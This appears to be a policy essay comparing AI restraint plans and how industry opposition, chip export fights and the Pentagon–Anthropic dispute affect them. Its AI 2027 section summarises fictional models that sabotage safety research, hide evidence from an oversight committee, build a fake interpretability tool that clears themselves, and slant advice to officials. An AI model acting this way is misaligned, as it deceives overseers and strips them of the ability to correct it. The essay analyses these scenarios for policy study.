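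### Nvidia's fight over chip controls

Nvidia has already rejected kill switches, a central part of this scheme. In an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company says its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It adds that they also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. A flaw in a remote switch could be dangerous there, so the objection concerns safety as well as business. The objection is weaker against Aguirre's version, which would apply to specialised AI chips in large clusters.

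Nvidia also lobbied in Washington against limits on its sales. In 2025, with White House support, it led an effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill.

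Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump may also have had his own reasons for the decision.

Nvidia's position in Congress became much weaker in late 2026. US intelligence officials suspected that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was working for China, which China denied. She had been close to Huang. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible export violations. Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress.

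Supporters wanted to add three chip bills to the defence bill. They had started before the scandal broke, and by then the Senate's version already contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, Eastland reports, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed had agreed to include the three bills in the final text.

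| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China |

The bills had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Equipment makers did win one concession. The Match Act originally would have banned them from servicing restricted machines in China, but now they would need American permission.

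The argument over chip tracking is especially relevant to Aguirre's plan. An industry group that included Nvidia had said that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On November 30, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify their chips' locations with a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool dated from 2025 and already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A government that accepted the technical objection would have given up a measure that Nvidia could carry out. Officials should be similarly sceptical if chip makers say they cannot meter training runs, although metering is harder than locating a chip.

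So governments can overcome Nvidia's opposition, at least on exports. But rivalry with China helped these bills, and it would hurt the case for a training cap in the United States. Nvidia also had less to lose from export limits than from a cap at home, which would affect its main customers. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and its sales of less advanced chips there came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2.5 percent of its total revenue in the previous quarter.

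Aguirre's cap might still cost Nvidia less than MIRI's treaty would. The cap limits the computation that goes into each model, not the number of chips a company may own, and Aguirre expects smaller models to need huge amounts of hardware. If he is right, Nvidia could sell many chips for running permitted models. It would lose the sales that depend on ever larger training runs, and no one knows what share of its total sales those are.

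Aguirre's first step also depends on a president willing to upset Nvidia. When Huang resigned in November, Trump personally pressed the company's directors to bring him back, and they did so 11 days after he resigned. A president that close to a chip maker could still impose a cap, but probably wouldn't.

### Do investors misjudge their own interest?

Aguirre also thinks some opponents misjudge their own interests. He finds it "frankly baffling" that a venture capitalist would want to allow a runaway to AGI, because he expects such systems and the companies behind them to consume every start-up. He believes many technology companies also fail to realise that AGI would eventually displace them. If he could convince investors, part of the industry might support restraint.

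The argument is strongest for investors who only own companies that build on other firms' models. These companies might do well under a cap, since their suppliers could not easily replace them with a much more capable system. The argument is weaker for investors who own part of an AI laboratory. Suppose a fund has $900 million in start-ups and $100 million in a laboratory. If AGI made the start-ups worthless but increased the laboratory's value twentyfold, the fund would have $2 billion instead of $1 billion. It would gain as long as the laboratory's value rose more than tenfold.

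Aguirre would answer that the laboratory would soon lose control of its AGI, so the $2 billion would be worth little. But opponents of restraint already reject or discount that danger. Investors who think AGI is far away would see the cap as a cost with no benefit. Others may expect to sell their shares before any disaster. Even an investor who agreed with Aguirre completely could not stop AGI by refusing to invest, because someone else would supply the money.

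Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in start-ups and has financed several of the campaigns against AI laws. Aguirre believes the firm is misjudging its interests, and he may be right, but a plan should not count on investors changing their minds when they have had years to hear this argument.

### A cap above every existing model

Aguirre chose a cap on training compute that no model had reached by March 2025. By his estimates, it was 10 to 100 times the compute used to train the leading models. MIRI's cap is far below the frontier.

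A limit should be easier to pass before it constrains any company. No company would have to withdraw a product or cancel a finished model, and legislators could truthfully say that the law would not affect any existing service. Companies that doubt they will ever need 10^27 FLOP would have little reason to fight it.

But companies and investors also care about future models. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which no model was then known to have reached, and most AI companies still opposed it. Reuters reports that AI-related stocks fell worldwide in September 2026 after industry leaders called for slower development. If calls for slower development can lower share prices, a legal cap on the next generation of models would alarm investors even if it did not affect current ones.

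The advantage is also temporary, because once a company has trained a model above the cap, the proposal would threaten an existing product. A data centre performing 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, could reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in about 116 days, and one five times as fast could reach it in 23. Aguirre expected companies to increase their computation by orders of magnitude over several years.

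If a government adopted the cap early, the biggest fight would come just before it began to restrict companies. A company that had spent, say, $50 billion on a data centre for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would ask the government to raise the cap to 10^28 and could point to the jobs and investment at risk. Aguirre wants the cap to be adjustable, since it might need to fall as algorithms improve, so the company could present the increase as an adjustment. An international agreement would make the cap harder to raise because other countries would have to consent, but it comes late in his plan.

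His cap is therefore probably easier to adopt than MIRI's, but also easier to weaken. It is not necessarily the worse option, because an early cap would give regulators time to register clusters and test the chips' security features before any company had a large financial reason to break the rules.

### What remains if Congress sides with the industry

Existing tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for harm, is the part of the plan that depends least on Congress, because an injured person can sue without any senator's support. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) note that people are already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and that one case has ended in a settlement. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is generally thought not to cover generative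 AI, because the company's model helps produce the content.

Courts could go further on their own. American judges developed strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities case by case, and a state court might apply it to AGI, though probably only after serious harm, and companies would appeal. Until then, these lawsuits may improve how companies treat their customers, but they give companies little reason to cancel a training run that has not hurt anyone.

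State legislatures could also pass stricter liability laws, and state attorneys general could enforce them. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, and many of the party's candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. States with few AI companies have less to lose if those companies object.

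A Congress that actively helped the industry could remove much of this liability. Section 230 is a precedent for exempting a young industry from ordinary liability. The June 2026 draft on preemption was more limited. Saxena reports that it would have overridden state laws on how companies build models but left general consumer-protection law in place. It might well have overridden strict liability for training an AGI, as a rule on building models, but it probably would not have blocked a lawsuit over a chatbot that harmed a child.

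The training and operating caps and the new licensing agency would not survive a Congress and president captured by the industry. Chip tracking probably would, because politicians who oppose any limit on American developers still want to keep advanced chips out of China. If the three chip bills pass, the United States will have a legal basis for tracking its most advanced chips abroad. A later government that wanted a cap could build on that system, but it would first have to extend it to data centres in the United States, where Nvidia's biggest customers are.

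## Situational Awareness: the national security state takes charge of the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the government will take over the AI companies' most important work because it wants superintelligence for itself, so he does not expect anyone to have to persuade Congress to stop the companies. This motive is more familiar than preventing extinction, since governments have always spent heavily on weapons. He assumes that national security overrides commercial interest once the stakes are clear, so his plan hardly mentions industry opposition.

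The plan in *Situational Awareness* needs the government to overrule AI companies on two matters. The companies would have to accept security tight enough to stop Chinese spies, and slow down if their systems became hard to control. The plan leaves out a compute cap, but it would be unfair to fault it for that because it was not meant to limit AI.

### From frightening demonstrations to a government project

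In *Situational Awareness*, the government takeover of the laboratories starts when AI's military importance becomes obvious. Aschenbrenner expected shocking advances around 2025 or 2026, followed by a demonstration that a model could help novices make biological weapons or could hack critical systems by itself. Discovering Chinese spies inside American laboratories might add to the alarm. Officials become frightened in 2026 or 2027 and ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AI. By 2028 the project is under way, and a few hundred researchers have moved to a secure site.

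Aschenbrenner expects the government to act, though late and clumsily, based on two precedents. In late February 2020 few American politicians took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The government was slower to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report for months before the full effort began in December.

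*Situational Awareness* is vague about how the companies would join the government's project. It says the government might nationalise them, but that they would more likely become contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are, perhaps in a joint venture between cloud providers, laboratories and the state. They would agree "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", as they did when they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. That precedent is weak, because a company gives up far less by promising to test its models than by merging with its rivals. *Situational Awareness* leaves the details as "a story for another day", although they would determine who controls the project.

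The idea has spread since he published it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and laboratory executives, about how such a project could work and how it could fail.

Some of his economic forecasts have held up well. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of the series, he estimated that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend nearly 50% more than that, though not all of it on AI. His political forecast is harder to judge because its deadline has not passed. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the technical forecast rested on assumptions that needed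 more scrutiny. If AGI comes later than he predicted, the government takeover presumably would too.

### What the companies would have to accept

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says the laboratories protect the secrets of AGI no better than an ordinary start-up protects its software. He says thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He complains that most of the leading laboratories have refused even basic security measures if these require any sacrifice, and that "startup attitudes and commercial interests" take priority over the national interest.

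*Situational Awareness* attributes the laboratories' reluctance to tighten security to competition. If better security slows research by 10 percent, a laboratory that adopts it alone falls behind its American rivals. If all of them adopt it, none falls behind the others, and the country keeps a lead that China would otherwise steal. A government order binding every laboratory could solve this problem, and some laboratories might welcome it.

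The full list of measures would burden the laboratories much more. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Data centres would have guards like those of the most secure military bases and no connection to outside networks. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security against hostile states would slow research a lot. In the talk *Security*, a leader of a cross-industry task force of about 40 people says the group wants to give American laboratories the option of top-level security within three years, which would leave the decision with the companies.

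Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the data centres that run finished models as for those that train them. But a data centre without an internet connection cannot serve customers online, so a company would have to withhold its best model from them. He accepts this and expects private civilian uses to flourish once the most dangerous period is over. Investors might not wait that long. He forecasts that revenue from AI products will pay for much of the early construction, so the government would have to replace that money or settle for weaker security.

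Situational Awareness quotes Marc Andreessen, who also worried about spying and assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Andreessen's firm later financed campaigns against state AI laws. The two positions are consistent, because those laws mostly deal with other dangers, but they show that people who share a fear of China can still disagree about how much control the government should have.

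### Spending the lead on safety

The second kind of restraint is a delay during a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research. Aschenbrenner (2024) regards controlling AI systems much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that things could easily go wrong during this period. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says the United States might need to pause for six months in the middle of it or move much of its computing power to safety research.

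Situational Awareness emphasizes staying ahead of China because a large lead would give the United States time to pause. With a 24-month lead, it could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead, the same pause would put it four months behind. The paper calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it in secret. It proposes winning first and then offering China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on Chinese projects.

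MIRI's treaty would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres, whereas no outsider could insist on a pause in Aschenbrenner's project. American officials would have to choose one themselves while believing they were in a race for national survival. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his heavy emphasis on national security dangerous and says he fails to consider a pause adequately. He does consider short pauses, but the critique has a point, because officials who took over the laboratories to beat China would find it very hard to stop the work there.

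Companies could also dispute the size of the lead, since nobody would know exactly how far China had got. A contractor that wanted to continue could cite the most alarming intelligence estimate. In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, officials are considering a three-month delay when they hear that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

### Fewer rules for power plants

*Situational Awareness* favors the same energy policies as the companies. It estimates that the largest training cluster around 2030 could need 100 gigawatts, more than 20 percent of American electricity production. Natural gas could supply that power with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. The paper calls the barriers to building this in the United States "entirely self-made" and blames slow permits, rules on transmission lines, environmental reviews and climate commitments, including those of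 Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It calls for the federal government to grant exemptions, override utility regulation and open up land.

These measures have to come early, since gas plants take about two years to build. The companies would therefore get faster permits first, and the pause that might cost them money would come last, if at all. A government could use this order by giving permits only to companies that met strict security standards. Aschenbrenner does not link permits to security in his chapter on power. He argues that the alternative is to build the clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, and having that alternative would make a company's threat to build abroad much more effective.

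He also has a financial interest in the construction. The chapter ends with a hint to investors that the growth he predicts is "not even close to fully priced in" to the shares of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. A course page from Aalborg University put his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, at over $1.5 billion, though that figure is now old. An AI fund would probably gain if Congress spent trillions on chips and power, and it might lose from a long pause. His financial interest is a reason to look more carefully at the parts of the plan that pay the industry, but it doesn't refute his argument, and he also wants the companies to accept security measures that could lower their profits.

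### Does national security override profit?

Aschenbrenner's best evidence is Covid. Governments closed businesses nationwide, and no industry lobby could stop them. But the closures were temporary, and Congress spent heavily to compensate businesses and workers. The example shows that a frightened government can impose huge costs for a short time, especially if it pays compensation. A six-month pause might be possible on those terms, but years of secrecy would be harder.

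Chip exports to China should be an easy case for Aschenbrenner's assumption, because they set one company's sales against the military rivalry at the centre of his argument. He praised the American export controls as "incredibly prescient" and guessed that they might triple the cost of computation for Chinese laboratories. Yet the Trump administration approved Nvidia's H200 sales to China in December 2025, so the rivalry did not automatically outweigh commercial interests.

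The tougher export measures of late 2026 fit his theory better. The suspicions about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, resemble the spy scandal that he expected to prompt Washington to act, although the push for the chip bills had begun earlier. But these measures only restrict who can buy American chips, so American companies remain free to train any model they like.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

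A dispute over military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comes closer to the situation he describes. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. That September, the Defense Department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says the restrictions also cover weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

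In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally gives to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use its models in military work. The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising it. She called one supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal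 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block military functions the Pentagon considered authorised.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the administration opposed on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings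 that favoured the executive. The government's legal power over contractors could therefore shrink again.

The case supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because the government was willing to hurt a leading AI company over a military question and a court let it. He thinks no chief executive should have the final say over such a powerful weapon, and the Pentagon took much the same position on Claude.

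But Anthropic has not given in to the pressure. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract. The military also depended on Claude to some degree. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC.

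Aschenbrenner wants all the leading laboratories inside one project, but the Pentagon responded to a disagreement with one of them by excluding it. The government could have used other legal powers to compel the company, and might do so in a real emergency.

The purpose of the pressure is a bigger problem for his plan. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model, not for developing AI too fast or guarding it too loosely. A state that can coerce one firm may still not want to restrain the industry. Anthropic's competitors had little reason to object, since they could take over its military contracts. But a general slowdown would cost all of them money, so they would probably oppose it together.

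### Could contractors resist?

A government has the most power over a defence contractor when it is the only customer. Aschenbrenner notes that Boeing is allowed to sell civilian aircraft to anyone but stealth fighters only to the government. If Boeing refused to change a fighter's design, it would have no other buyer. An AI company can sell the same model to banks, hospitals and the Pentagon, and the Pentagon may be a small customer.

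The government had more control over Aschenbrenner's historical examples, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, than it would have over the AI industry, because it funded them. By his figures, each programme cost about $100 billion a year at its peak in today's money. The four big technology companies planned to invest about seven times that in 2026, without needing Congress to appropriate it. Aschenbrenner expects the government to appropriate trillions, which would make it a much more important customer, but the industry would already own the data centres and employ most of the experts.

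A merger would also remove the threat that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The department could ban Claude because other companies sell AI models. If all the leading laboratories belonged to one joint venture, the government would have no other supplier. Merging them would improve safety by ending their commercial race, but the combined company would be harder to discipline than any single laboratory.

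The rules for nuclear weapons suggest a better arrangement. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that private companies help make parts for these weapons but may never possess a finished one, and he concedes that his version of the AI project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. The government could follow the nuclear rule more closely by owning the data centres and holding the model weights itself. A contractor could then refuse to work but could not start a training run without permission. The government would still need its own engineers to understand the runs it was approving.

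### If public money arrives and the companies keep control

Suppose the project starts in 2028. Congress pays for a $1 trillion cluster, the federal government overrides local objections to the power plants, and three laboratories merge. Their executives run the research under contract and receive a bonus for each new level of capability. A year later, engineers get ambiguous results from their safety tests on a new model, and some want to delay the next training run by three months.

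The official in charge has to ask the contractor how serious the problem is, because the contractor's staff designed the tests. The contractor's managers say the results are probably harmless, and they may sincerely believe it. If the cluster loses its value evenly over four years, a three-month delay uses up about $62.5 billion of that value. Engineers could spend the delay on safety research, so the money would not all be wasted, but the contractor would still have to wait for its bonus.

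Outsiders could do little to help, because the results would be secret and journalists, state officials and most members of Congress would never see them. A worried engineer who leaked them could go to prison, since Aschenbrenner lists the threat of imprisonment among the government's advantages in keeping secrets. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but those officials would still depend on the contractor for most of their technical information. When companies argued against safety rules in New York and California, their opponents could at least read the bills.

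If the government would not overrule the companies, it would probably carry out some parts of his plan and drop others.

| Part of the plan | Effect on the companies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for chips and power | Large gain | Goes ahead |
| Fewer rules on energy and construction | Faster growth | Goes ahead |
| Protection from foreign spies | Gain if the state pays, loss if they must withhold models from customers | Goes ahead in part |
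| Keeping the technology from other countries | Fewer foreign rivals, but lost sales | Goes ahead in part |
| Slowing down for safety | Delay and lost income | Rarely happens |

The state's money and secrecy would then help the leading companies go faster. That could be worse than having no project, because in a private race the government could at least play several firms off against each other. Better security would still be a benefit. If it kept China from stealing American models, the United States would have a longer lead, though the companies might never agree to use that lead to slow down.

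The government could reduce this danger through the terms of the contract. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could start, and protected ways to dissent. If thresholds were fixed in advance, the contractor would have to argue for an exception instead of the official having to argue for a pause. The contract could also pay the companies as much during a pause as during a training run.

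The companies would accept such terms most readily before the merger, while the government could still choose between them and had not yet paid for the cluster. But Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late, so it might have to negotiate in a hurry with companies it could no longer do without.

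## AI 2027: a government that depends on the company it oversees

In *AI 2027*, the President is almost the only person who could stop OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company. But he seldom uses that power, because he learns most of what he knows about OpenBrain's AI from the company itself and believes he needs that AI to beat China.

The members of the AI Futures Project hope that none of their forecast comes true. They don't recommend even the "slowdown" ending, although they think slowing down is a better choice than racing.

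### From a contract to a committee

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 has enough knowledge of biology by late 2025 to help terrorists, and the company assures the government that the model will refuse to do so. A year later, the Defense Department starts buying cyber, data analysis and research services from OpenBrain. In early 2027, the company has not released its best model, Agent-2. About 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know what it can do, according to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland, and only five of those officials come from the government's AI safety institute.

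A White House staffer then drafts options ranging from doing nothing to nationalising the company. The President defers to his advisers, technology industry leaders who warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 anyway, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help guard the company.

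The tighter security leaves outsiders with fewer ways to learn about the danger. Everyone who works on the models now needs a clearance, and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their access or their jobs because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment. But the company counts only public release as deployment, so British officials don't see the models it keeps internal.

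In August 2027 the President wonders whether the AI systems are on his side, and OpenBrain tells him that extensive tests show they are obedient. A month later, the company's own safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work. The public learns of this in October, when a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*.

Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest. Instead, it amends the company's contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

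The story splits into two endings at this vote. The margin is 6–4 in both, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down, and a small group of people keeps control of AI.

AI 2027 doesn't say how many of the ten votes the company holds. If it holds five and its leaders vote together, they need only one official's vote to keep Agent-4 running. Even if all the officials agreed to stop it, they would still need an executive's vote.

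### Who puts pressure on whom

Ordinary lobbying plays a small part in the story. The main attempts to influence decisions are these:

| Date in the story | Who applies pressure | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Technology leaders who advise the President | Prevent nationalisation | Success |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's American rivals | Get regulations that slow OpenBrain | Failure |
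| October 2027 | The technology industry and intelligence agencies | Persuade Congress that the race must go on | Congress is unconvinced |
| November 2027, race ending | OpenBrain's leaders | Get the President to reject a pause treaty with China | Success |
| From December 2027, race ending | Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4 | Gain autonomy and political influence | Success |

OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation only because they are losing, and they ask too late, since the company already has the President's support. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that OpenBrain cares so much about him because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop it. The White House can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

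AI 2027 was published in April 2025, before Congress first considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Its note was right that AI companies would want preemption and that a president might help them get it. But the Senate rejected the moratorium and several states later passed AI laws, so the legislatures were less passive than the note suggests.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits *AI 2027* less well. The US government excluded a leading laboratory from military work, whereas the government in the scenario backs down from replacing a single executive. One likely reason is that the Pentagon had other suppliers, while OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two competitors only one month behind because several companies seemed to be close to the lead by early 2026.

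Close competition would also let officials ask one laboratory to check another's safety claims. The check would be less reliable if all the laboratories used similar methods, since each would have a reason to play down a problem it shared.

### Dependence without lobbying

If Congress had banned all lobbying and campaign donations by AI companies before AI 2027 begins, little in the story would change. OpenBrain would still run the tests that the President relies on, the military would still want OpenBrain's hacking tools, and the company's executives would still vote on the committee. A lobbying ban helps when companies push officials to ignore good information, but officials in this story have little information that OpenBrain did not produce.

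The company's leaders are also poorly informed. Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and runs its cybersecurity, and no human at the company can fully follow its work. AI 2027 compares Agent-4's attempt to subvert OpenBrain to a corporation trying to capture its regulator. Even an honest chief executive could then mislead the committee by passing on what Agent-4 had led him to believe.

In the race ending, Agent-5 identifies what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which works in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted with the results and gives Agent-5 more freedom.

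In AI 2027, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly by the end of 2027, and most people with access talk to it for hours every day. It slants its advice and trades favours, for example by telling one official what a certain senator wants in return for support. An official who stopped using it would lose an excellent assistant and fall behind colleagues who kept it. This is structural power in Lindblom's sense, except that officials depend on the company for advice as well as investment.

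### Can AI out-persuade people?

In an appendix, the AI Futures Project says that Agent-5 does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", only very well, and does not claim that it could talk anyone into anything. The story would still make sense, it says, if Agent-5 were no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. The plot therefore depends more on officials trusting and relying on the AI than on superhuman persuasion.

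*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that AI can persuade ordinary people better than experts can. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

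The researchers gave the human side every advantage they could. They picked 87 people from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, got about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

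| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points in the first experiment. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

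Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Officials are harder to persuade. The participants were ordinary members of the public in a short text chat, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. A senator has staff, donors and party leaders, hears from the other side, and may lose a primary over one vote. AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, and a committee chair usually knows far more about a bill than these participants did. A busy minister might not read 294-word replies, but the minister's staff might, and an AI that can answer every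 question about a draft amendment within seconds would be useful to them.

The experiments also don't show that owning an AI model gives a company an advantage. The tested models included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and campaigners for restraint can also use such models. An owner gains an advantage only if it keeps a better model for itself, as OpenBrain does. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that lobbying firms with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger arguments. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real bill.

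### What has to go right in the slowdown ending

The outcome is much better if the committee votes to slow down, but only after a long series of lucky events. OpenBrain's leaders bring in several dozen outside researchers, which gives the company about five times as many alignment experts. The researchers question separate copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting each other. This persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut the model down, although Kokotajlo and Lifland say much less evidence would have satisfied most people. OpenBrain then builds a model whose reasoning people can read. This model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

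The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close the most advanced AI projects at OpenBrain's five nearest competitors. He sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. *Situational Awareness* describes a similar merger but doesn't explain how the companies come to agree. In *AI 2027*, the rival executives accept token payments and agree not to sue in return for places on the merged project for themselves and many of their staff. If they had resisted, the takeover would have been "a huge political and legal nightmare".

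In AI 2027, the government overcomes industry opposition by giving its opponents a share of the power. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The restraint favours the leading firm, because its competitors have to stop while it gets their chips.

The slowdown is also short, delaying superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but China is close behind. The President has already chosen a strategy called "We win, they lose". A note credits the phrase to Marc Andreessen and calls him a "billionaire lobbyist".

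Nothing in the committee's design makes it independent of the company. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, and the full committee must approve changes to its instructions. These rules make it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but they don't stop the whole committee from acting against the public.

The outside checks are more useful. A leak first puts the company under pressure, and outside researchers get the evidence against Agent-4. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI, partly because a member might otherwise talk to the press. The forecasters still think the committee will eventually have to either surrender its power or use it to end democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible.

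### Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, told Axios that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the United States and China might regulate AI together. Alexander wrote some of the plan's text but is not listed as a co-author. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation after several alarming advances, and China accepts because it is losing the race. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move the chips to licensed data centres where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. A country that cheated might be able to build a dangerous military AI with the remaining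 1.5 percent, but the group behind the plan calculates that this would take more than ten years.

Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would let companies keep training better models. Both countries would set the same ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people and use it to solve alignment before anyone built superintelligence. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan basically an arms control deal, and argues for opening up the research itself so that people could "learn what's scary and stop doing that".

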